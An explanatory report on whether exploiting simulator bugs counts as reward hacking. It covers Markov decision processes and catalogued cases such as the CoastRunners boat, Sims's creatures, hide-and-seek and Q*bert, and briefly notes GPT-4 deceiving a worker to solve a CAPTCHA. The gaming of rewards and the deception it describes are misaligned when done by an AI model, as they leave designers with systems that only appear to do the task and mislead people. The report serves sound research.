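# Simulator bugs and the definition of reward hacking

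## How a task is specified to a learning agent, and where it can go wrong

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The term is used mostly in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers choose the reward and hope that the behavior that earns the most is the behavior they want. Sometimes they choose badly. In many recorded cases, though, the reward matches what the designers want, and the program collects it through a fault in the simulated world where it trains, such as a collision that the physics code misses or, in a simulated aircraft landing, a braking force so large that it overflowed and registered as zero. Does exploiting such a fault count as reward hacking when the reward itself is correct?

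Researchers disagree about whether exploiting a simulator bug counts as reward hacking, and much of the disagreement comes from which parts of a task their definitions allow to vary. Those parts have standard names.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of a task for a learning agent, which is whatever makes the decisions. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the world moves to its next state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent, so a robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the outside world.

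Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write an MDP as six ingredients:

- the **states** the world can be in;
- the **actions** open to the agent;
- the **transition function**, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state (in a simulator, this is the physics code);
- the **starting states**, with the probability of each;
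- the **reward** for taking an action in a state;
- the **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value.

The word "Markov" signals a restriction. The chance of each next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a single run of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards. The value of the policy, written J(π), is its expected return, the average over many runs. Training is a search for policies with high value.

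Skalse and colleagues use "environment" to mean an MDP without its reward, which leaves the states, actions, transition function, starting states and discount factor. But in the textbook chapter, the environment also produces the rewards. The narrower sense is more useful for asking which part of a task contains a fault.

Value can also take a form that pulls the reward apart from everything else. Let F(s, a) be the visit count of a policy, meaning the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. Then

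J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over every pair of a state and an action. The designers supply R. The visit counts F come from the policy and the environment together.

Suppose a robot has two states, upright and fallen, and always starts upright. While upright, it can walk, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or run, which earns 3. Walking never makes it fall, but each step of running has a one in three chance of doing so. Once the robot falls, it stays down and earns 0 per step, whatever action it tries. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

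If the robot always walks, it stays upright forever, and its visit count for walking while upright is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of walking is 1 × 10 = 10. If it always runs, it stays upright at each step with probability 2/3, so each term in the sum is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 times the previous one, and the count is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. The remaining 7.5 visits happen on the floor and earn nothing. The value of running is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, so walking is better.

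### Proxy reward and true reward

Somebody has to choose R, which the formula takes as given. The proxy reward is the one a system trains on. The true reward is the one that would express what the designers want, and they may never have written it down.

The standard example of a gap between the intended task and the reward is a boat race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a computer game. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing a race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route and are not directly rewarded for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets,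 timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way.

Designers keep using proxies like this because, as OpenAI's post concedes, it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want an agent to do. Rewards for intermediate progress are a common source of trouble. The textbook chapter warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them but lose the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) similarly treats the boat's points as a shaping reward, one given for steps toward a goal, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is best.

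Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the game malfunctioned, but its layout still mattered. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. Whether a proxy causes problems can therefore depend on the environment.

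### What a physics simulator does

A robot ultimately has to work under the real world's transition function, but researchers rarely do most of their training there. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, with wear, falls and a person standing by to reset the machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a simulator can run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time. They also note that no simulator is perfect, and that a policy can do very well in one simply by exploiting its inaccuracies and corner cases.

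Those inaccuracies come from the way simulators work. A simulator cuts time into short steps, often of a few milliseconds, and computes the state at the end of each step from the state at its start. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as three stages. Collision detection finds which bodies touch or overlap, and where. Contact resolution works out the impulses that keep them from passing through each other. Time integration then moves everything forward. In a common scheme, which the documentation of the physics engine MuJoCo sets out, the integration for a step of length h is two lines of arithmetic:

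new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

Real bodies accelerate and move continuously, so this is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the step h gets longer. According to MuJoCo's documentation, too large a step makes the simulation unstable, while too small a step adds computing time without meaningfully improving accuracy.

Time-stepping errors are most visible in collisions. An object moving at 20 metres per second covers 8 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can be in front of a thin wall at one check and behind it at the next, having passed straight through. Engineers call this tunnelling. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another simulator, lists it among the ordinary consequences of large steps. MuJoCo has an optional setting that checks ahead along each object's path to prevent it. MuJoCo also approximates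 shapes. For collisions, it replaces an irregular mesh with its convex hull, roughly the shape one would get by shrink-wrapping it, so the hollow of a cup fills in unless the user builds the cup from several pieces.

Most of the simulators that robotics researchers use still take fixed time steps, a practice that *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) traces to computer graphics and video games, which favour speed over accuracy. Aerospace and automotive engineers use more accurate tools that shorten the step whenever the estimated error grows too large, but these become very slow on typical robot tasks, which involve hard contacts. Kurtz and Castro propose a faster version of these tools.

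A fault can also come from a single badly chosen number. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied a benchmark task in which a robot places a can in a basket. In one episode the robot put the can down correctly, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single physics step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. They traced these ejections to a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. Small pieces of a thin wall fell below the threshold, and the engine then computed an overlap of about two centimetres between objects that were not touching. The solver removed this overlap in one step, which ejected the can. With a smaller threshold, one of the robot policies succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

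That fault hurt the policy, so nobody would call it cheating. But if the task had been to throw the can as far as possible, trial and error would presumably have found the same kick and reinforced it. The policy could then have repeated it reliably, because a simulator like MuJoCo is deterministic (the same saved state gives the same next state, at least within one version on one type of machine).

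### Two places for a fault

Both sorts of mistake can occur with the walking robot. Suppose the designers want exactly the task described earlier but get one number wrong.

| Version of the task | Reward for a running step | Chance that running topples the robot | Value of always walking | Value of always running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 3 | 1 in 3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Fault in the reward | 5 | 1 in 3 | 10 | 12.5 |
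| Fault in the transition function | 3 | none | 10 | 30 |

Either mistake makes running look better than walking, so the designers end up with a robot that runs and falls over. By the designers' own standard, its policy is worth 7.5. In the middle row, they set the reward for running too high, which is a simpler version of the boat's problem. In the bottom row, the reward is the one they wanted, but the simulator doesn't model falls.

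However, the two faults affect value differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Raising the reward for running by two thirds raises its value by two thirds. Halving the chance of a fall raises the value from 7.5 to 12, and removing it entirely raises the value to 30, because each avoided fall also lets the agent earn reward on the steps that follow.

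A fault in the transition function can also go unnoticed. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between a policy's value in simulation and in reality its performance gap. With the faulty physics, the gap is 22.5 for running and zero for walking, so testing the simulator only on walking would not reveal the fault. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a similar problem in neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. The 10,000 recorded rows contained no falls. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but in the versions with a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside the learned model.

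A simulator is faulty only relative to a reference environment. For a robot that will eventually work in the real world, that is the real world; for a game or a purely virtual task, it is the world the designers meant to build. A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores well only because the simulator differs from the reference environment. Dharna and colleagues divide their cases in roughly this way, into flawed reward signals and environments with glitches or missing constraints, but they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task.

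The wider phenomenon has two common names, specification gaming and reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Dharna and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms, but the two definitions differ in how they apply to simulator exploits.

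Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the specification, so on their view a simulator exploit is specification gaming like any other. Skalse and colleagues define hacking as a relation between two reward functions in the same environment, which does not obviously cover a bug in the simulated physics. One way to cover it is to have the true reward score the exploit low, on the grounds that designers would do so if they saw it. The remaining view is that such exploits need a separate definition that holds the reward fixed and compares two transition functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies the mathematics for this view.

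## What the catalogues of cases record

Researchers have collected such cases for years, and any definition of reward hacking has to account for them. Three collections cover the best-known ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions by people who work with evolutionary algorithms. *Specification Gaming Examples* is a list maintained by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, and anyone can submit a case to it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, August 2026) is a sequel to the 2018 collection, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning.

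Most of the older cases involve evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as robot designs or computer programs, and scores each one with a fitness function. It then copies the best candidates with random changes to make a new generation, and repeats the process many times. The fitness function serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning.

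### Free energy

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints, and bred some of them for swimming speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physics code at first used a simple Euler method to step time forward, which worked well for ordinary movement. At higher speeds its errors accumulated, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The errors added energy that had no physical source, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

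A weight on a frictionless spring shows how time steps can create energy. The simplest Euler method moves each body at the velocity it had when the step began. Suppose the weight swings with angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. At every step of length h, the arithmetic multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (hω)²,

although the energy of a real spring of this kind would stay constant. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a weight that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step. If it swings five times a second, it gains about 10% per step. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the formula suggests why fast twitching paid so well: the error grows with the square of the frequency.

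Sims also bred creatures for jumping, and these found a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. After Sims patched such faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. In a bibliography of genetic programming, Langdon quotes the 1994 paper's warning that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project, Sims also mentions a video of "bloopers" that shows creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

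Nick Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator chose a time step for each robot, with shorter time steps for robots with more cells because it treated them as less stable. Over the generations the robots shrank to only a few cells, so their time steps became long. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between time steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine pushed the cells back up, and the robots used this force to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

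This case is closely related to tunnelling, but here each robot's body determined the length of its own time step, so changing the body could make the physics less accurate. Lehman and colleagues report that the problem was fixed by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the time step was calculated.

### An overflow, a wall and a pile of atoms

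In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. A landing aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the algorithm almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bug, so Feldt suspected the physics simulator.

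The fault was an overflow, in which a number too large for the memory allotted to it can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 65,535 back to 0. The evolved programs created forces so large that the simulator sometimes computed the force on the aircraft as zero. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, and zero force meant no stress. Feldt wanted a gentle landing, so the fitness function rewarded the right thing, but the simulator computed the force incorrectly.

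In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players trained robots by placing obstacles for them to get around. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

William Punch's case looks similar but has a different structure. Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. An evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements that had low energy according to the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge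 condition?" The physicists patched the model, but ended the collaboration when the next results broke a different physical law.

As Lehman and colleagues describe this search, the algorithm proposes an arrangement, the physics model computes its energy, and that energy determines the fitness. Any mistake in the model's physics is therefore also a mistake in the score. Nothing in this search moves or acts, whereas Feldt's simulator modelled a landing and the fitness function then scored the resulting forces.

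### Hide-and-seek

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The agents earned rewards for hiding or finding, but not for handling objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters from the objects. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to move ramps up to the shelters and jump in.

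Some later behaviour depended on the physics of the environment. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move both itself and the box. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

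These two tricks depend on different kinds of fault. The ramp went through a wall because the contact physics failed to keep solid objects apart. Surfing was possible because of the way the designers had set up the agents' movement, without considering what an agent could do while standing on a box. If the reference environment is the playground the designers meant to build, both tricks are simulator exploits, but testing the physics engine for numerical errors would catch only the ramp trick.

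An earlier version of the game had a simpler fault. Its floor went on forever, and the hiders had a head start. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away backwards, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. To fix this, the developers put walls around the play area and added a penalty to the reward for agents that went outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls.

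The records of this episode differ slightly. OpenAI's own description, which *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes, mentions only the penalty. It also says the hiders ran off with a box "in rare cases". The difference matters little for understanding the mechanism, but it matters for estimating how often the behaviour occurred.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

One widely cited case used physical hardware instead of a simulator. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. They used a board of programmable switches that connected components such as transistors. They left out capacitors, which usually set the timing in such a circuit, to see whether evolution would produce another way to keep time.

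Dharna and colleagues describe a fitness function that rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit turned out to be a radio receiver. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the signal was steady enough to score well.

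The transition function here was the real world's, so there was no physics code to get wrong. Bird and Layzell pointed to the fitness function, which rewarded amplifiers even when their output was noise. But the laboratory also mattered, because the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without computers. A longer sample might have exposed the fluctuations, and a shielded room would have blocked the signal. A definition that covers only faulty simulators would exclude this case, even though the circuit depended on a signal that happened to be present where it evolved.

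### How the catalogues sort them

Lehman and colleagues sort their cases into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases in which the score did not measure what the researcher wanted. "Unintended debugging" covers cases in which evolution revealed or exploited a fault in software or hardware. Of the other two, one covers legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers, and the other covers resemblances to natural biology.

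Sims's project provides clear examples of the first two categories. Before he evolved the twitching swimmers, Sims had tried to evolve creatures that moved across land, scoring them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going. The simulator modeled the falls correctly, but the score counted falling as travel. So Lehman and colleagues put the falling creatures under misspecified fitness functions and the twitching ones under unintended debugging.

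Punch's carbon atoms are harder to classify. Lehman and colleagues put them under misspecified fitness functions, even though they describe the second impossible result as "another edge case in the simulator". They group the case with an evolved lens system in which one lens was more than 20 metres thick, and with a reconstruction of underground rock layers that a geologist found absurd. In all three, they argue, the fitness function left out things that experts take for granted. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a lens that thick is useless but physically possible, whereas carbon atoms cannot all occupy one point. Still, the physics model supplied the score in Punch's search, which is some reason to call the fault a misspecified fitness function.

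Not every case under "unintended debugging" exploits a bug. In one, researchers had disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box so that the blow forced the gripper open around the box. In another, a change to a simulator had accidentally disabled a robot arm's main motor. This bug made the task harder, but the arm still reached its targets by slowly turning its elbow away and whipping it back, so that the whole robot swung round.

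Dharna and colleagues use five categories, including one for flawed rewards and another for weak environments. They put six cases under weak environments. These include hide-and-seek, the evolved radio, agents that trained in a learned model of the game Doom, and StarCraft II agents that left the area where the researchers' software controlled them. Another is a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips after researchers deliberately removed the rule that ended an episode when it fell. The last is the language model GPT-4, which told a human worker it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. "Environment" here means almost anything outside the reward that a system can use.

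Endless running in hide-and-seek shows why Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy. They write that this case could easily have gone under flawed rewards, but they put it under weak environments because the developers had changed both the reward and the environment. The humanoid is debatable for a different reason, which is that they describe it as exploiting bugs in a physics engine, but their account mentions only the missing rule and no error in the physics.

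Another category is defined by the type of AI, large general-purpose models, and leaves open whether the reward or the environment was at fault. It includes an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft. The agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was unusable, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The case involved both a glitch in the game and a flaw in the reward function, and fixing either would presumably have stopped the agent.

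Krakovna's list puts every case under the single heading of specification gaming, so these choices don't arise. This fits the broad definition Krakovna and colleagues use. All the cases in the table below appear in the list, although the other two catalogues divide them among four headings.

| Case | What the behaviour relied on | Catalogue | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | A tall body and correct physics | Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness functions |
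| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Integration errors and a collision bug | Lehman and colleagues | Unintended debugging |
| Cheney's soft robots | A long time step | Lehman and colleagues | Unintended debugging |
| Feldt's landing software | A numerical overflow | Lehman and colleagues | Unintended debugging |
| NERO's wall-climbing robots | A bug in the game engine | Lehman and colleagues | Unintended debugging |
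| Punch's carbon atoms | A gap in the energy model | Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness functions |
| Thompson's circuit | Quirks of one chip in one laboratory | Lehman and colleagues | Exceeding experimenter expectations |
| Hide-and-seek | Contact physics, movement rules and a missing boundary | Dharna and colleagues | Exploiting environmental weaknesses |
| The evolved radio | Signals from nearby computers | Dharna and colleagues | Exploiting environmental weaknesses |

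The catalogues differ on whether anything went wrong with Adrian Thompson's circuit. Thompson evolved it on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. The circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues consider it a valid solution, while Krakovna lists it as specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues also count a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows as a valid solution, but Dharna and colleagues call both that gait and the humanoid's movement on its hips exploits.

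### How many are simulator exploits?

The share of cases that count as simulator exploits depends on the counting rule. A strict rule counts only entries whose descriptions attribute the behaviour to a fault in a physics simulator, physics engine or physical model. In one copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, with cases up to 2021, eight of the 62 entries meet this rule.

Six of the eight are Sims's swimmers, his jumpers, Cheney's soft robots, Feldt's landing software, Punch's carbon atoms and hide-and-seek. In the seventh, a creature scored on its average height was supposed to stick to a ceiling, but it used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds. In the eighth, walking creatures pushed one leg into another, which produced phantom forces in the Box2D physics engine and let them slide along the ground.

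A looser rule would also count faults in games, emulators, other simulated tasks and learned models of an environment. It adds another eight entries:

- two from the game Montezuma's Revenge, though one of these may be an intended feature;
- one each from Q*bert, an ice hockey game and the space game Elite Dangerous;
- a block-stacking task in which a wall sensor could stay on after contact had ended;
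- two involving learned models, one of them the Doom case.

That makes 16 of 62, or about a quarter, compared with 13% under the strict rule.

Both numbers depend on how contributors wrote up their cases. The NERO robots are missing from both counts because their entry mentions only the wiggle, although Lehman and colleagues blame the game engine. The entry for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, is ambiguous. It says that the robot exploited a reward for forward speed, "resulting in overflow error", which makes the overflow sound like a result of the behaviour rather than its cause. Hide-and-seek counts once, although its entry lists four behaviours, and one of them, endless running, involved no error in the physics.

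The catalogues also overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. Five of the eight entries under the strict rule come from Lehman and colleagues, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*.

### What anecdotes can and cannot show

The anecdotes are good evidence that simulator exploits happen. Sims, Cheney, Feldt and Punch all co-wrote the 2018 collection, so their cases describe their own work, though some were recalling experiments from two decades earlier. The sources for Krakovna's list are more mixed. The cases of the ceiling creature and the creatures that slid on phantom forces both come from YouTube videos.

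Some of the cases are also good evidence of what caused the behavior, because fixing a suspected bug can test whether it was responsible. NERO's robots stopped climbing walls once the developers had fixed the engine, which supports the claim that the bug was the cause. A few cases like this are enough for deciding what counts as reward hacking, since any definition must either include or exclude them.

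The Lehman and Dharna collections do not show how often such exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues advertised for anecdotes on mailing lists and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and sometimes approached researchers who had already told them a good story. Neither collection records how many training runs produced nothing worth reporting.

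The catalogues are also biased toward undercounting. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix such bugs and publish only the final, successful experiment. Some exploits may also go unnoticed. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were nearly perfect almost immediately, but a fault that raised them by a few percent might have been mistaken for progress.

The 13% is therefore the share in Krakovna's list, and may be far from the true share of simulator exploits among all such failures. Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. They have long experience and may be right, but stories selected for being surprising cannot show that surprises are the rule. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. The survey would still rely on self-reports, and to estimate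 how common simulator exploits are, it would also have to cover what caused each surprise.

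## The view that the environment is part of the specification

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They use "task specification" to cover the reward, the choice of training environment, and any auxiliary rewards that designers add to help the agent learn. Designers who choose a physics engine have therefore specified part of the task. A fault in the engine is a fault in the specification, and an agent that exploits it is gaming the specification, as the boat did.

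There is good reason to count the environment as part of the specification, because a learning agent has no access to its designers' reasons. It acts, receives a new state and a reward, and adjusts its policy. Nothing it receives shows whether a state is the product of a bug. Dharna and colleagues point out that human players may respect unstated limits out of common sense or physical intuition, whereas an agent has to respect only the limits that someone has implemented.

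A fault in the simulator can also leave designers as badly off as a fault in the reward. The walking robot described earlier learned the same bad policy from an inflated reward as from a simulator in which it could not fall. If reward hacking is defined by whether designers got what they wanted, there is no reason to separate the two cases.

Some failures have no single faulty part. Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent stayed in a corner of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the novelty reward, the animated scenery and the agent's raw pixel input. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold for what counted as new, but it would be odd to conclude that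 only the reward was wrong.

### A failure of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues treat the exploitation of simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming. In their example, from a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, a simulated robot learning to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction that can be exploited by the agent", not the bug itself.

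An abstraction leaves out details on the assumption that they don't matter. Whoever set up the walker's task presumably assumed that a body cannot propel itself by tangling its own legs. If that were true, rewarding forward movement would be a reasonable way to reward walking. It was false in this simulator, so an agent could satisfy the specification without walking.

In their second example, which is hypothetical, designers build a system to optimise traffic and assume that the infrastructure for routing it has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities. A sufficiently clever agent could find one and use it. The road network and its computers are real, not simulated, so the transition function is the true one and only the designers' picture of it can be wrong. In the walker example, by contrast, the simulator's code departs from reality. In both cases, the designers believed something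 false about the world in which the agent would act.

The evolved radio is a documented case of this second kind. A definition of reward hacking limited to simulator bugs would exclude both the radio and the traffic system.

This is the best argument for the broad view, because it connects an apparent nuisance for simulator writers with a problem that would remain even if every simulator were perfect. It also suggests that patching bugs one at a time won't be enough. Designers rarely state these assumptions, and Krakovna and colleagues think most are details that never occurred to the designers. Krakovna and colleagues expect more such mistakes as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. They therefore ask whether people can design agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them, and leave the question open.

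However, the argument covers much more than simulator bugs. In another of their examples, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. The agent flipped the block over. Here too, the researchers had made a false assumption about what could happen in the environment, namely that the bottom face would be high only if the block was on top of something. OpenAI's researchers likewise assumed that the boat's score would reflect finishing the race.

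If a false assumption is enough for a failure of abstraction, nearly every badly chosen reward involves such a failure. That supports the claim that simulator exploits and flawed rewards have a common cause, but it doesn't help distinguish them. Krakovna and colleagues separate the two when they discuss solutions. Their closing list of challenges has one entry for capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function and another for avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain.

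### What a simulator stands for

The definition depends on what outcome was intended and where it was meant to happen. Feldt's evolved programs landed the aircraft almost perfectly according to the simulator's numbers. They count as failures only because of what the same commands would do to a real aircraft. The broad view therefore needs an intended environment as well as an intended reward.

Designers seldom write down either one. They could hardly do so for the environment, because a complete and exact description of the intended environment would itself be a simulator without the bug.

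The missing description matters little in the landing example. The simulator represents real aircraft, cables and drums, and engineers could measure the forces on them. They would not need to know what Feldt intended to tell that an enormous braking force is not zero.

Games usually don't represent anything outside themselves, so no measurement could show whether players of a virtual hide-and-seek should be able to surf on boxes. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers wanted strategies like those a human might try, without exploits of the physics engine. That answers the question, but only because the designers had a preference and someone recorded it. If they had liked box surfing and kept it, it would have been a feature of the game.

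Many cases fall in between. Nobody planned to build Sims's swimming creatures, so nobody could show that the simulator was wrong about them by comparing them with a physical machine. But swimming is something that happens in the real world, and Sims wanted movement that obeyed something like real mechanics. The creatures were also made of rigid blocks, unlike real animals, and nobody calls that a fault. Whether a departure from reality counts as a fault depends on what the simulation is for.

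### The Q\*bert bug

The difficulty is greatest when people other than the researchers designed the game. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies and trying to change the colour of every cube by landing on it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm on this and seven other Atari games. Each policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters that chose joystick movements from the pixels on the screen. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, let each one play an episode, and formed the next network from a weighted average of the 50 that did best under the game's own scoring.

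One of the resulting policies completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the policy collected close to a million points before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's counter, which goes no higher than 99,999, rolled over many times. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why any of this happened. The trick was unreliable, since 22 of 30 games played by the same network from slightly different starting conditions ended in a low score.

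Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the outcome the researchers intended. The agent did what they wanted if they wanted a high score, but if they wanted it to play Q\*bert well, the answer depends on which of several things they meant by Q\*bert.

Q\*bert was originally an arcade game. According to a University of Toronto page, Jeff Lee created it, Warren Davis developed it further, and Gottlieb released it in 1982. The researchers used a later version for the Atari 2600, a home console. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Davis said that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and probably would not occur in the arcade version. He added that he did not know the console version's code, so his opinion, though informed, is based on a different program.

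The researchers also ran the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware, rather than on a physical console. An emulator does represent something outside itself, so it can be wrong in the same way as a flight simulator. LS650 (2018) started a thread about the result on AtariAge, a hobbyist forum. One participant suspected faulty emulation, but another remembered seeing the blinking once on a real console.

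In 2020 a third participant proposed a cause in the game's code. The enemy that chases the player sometimes moves two squares at once, and near the bottom of the pyramid this could take it into a row that does not exist. The game would then keep writing the enemy's position into neighbouring memory, which holds the timer that ends the level, so the timer would never reach zero. A recollection and an untested theory are weak evidence, but if they are right, the emulator was faithful and the bug was in the original Atari game.

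| Which game is the reference | What the blinking platforms are |
|---|---|
| The 1982 arcade game | A fault, if Davis is right |
| The console version as its programmers meant it | Presumably a fault, since the level never ends |
| The console version as sold | Part of the game, if it happens on real hardware |
| The emulated game used in training | Part of the game |

Players of other games have sometimes settled on the version as sold. A Fortune (2024) article on Tetris describes players as beating the game when they reach a glitch that stops it from continuing. The article also mentions StackRabbit, an AI program that reached level 237 before the game crashed, but cautions that the program's results are not strictly comparable with human ones because it played a modified version. These players accept a bug as part of the game but still care which program they are playing. Their convention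 is sensible for a competition, but researchers are not required to adopt it.

For Q\*bert, the most natural reference is probably the game its programmers meant to make, because a level that can never end defeats the purpose of having levels. The million points would then be a simulator exploit in this report's sense. But this choice of reference rests on an inference about the programmers' purposes, which nobody can check against the world as they could with the aircraft.

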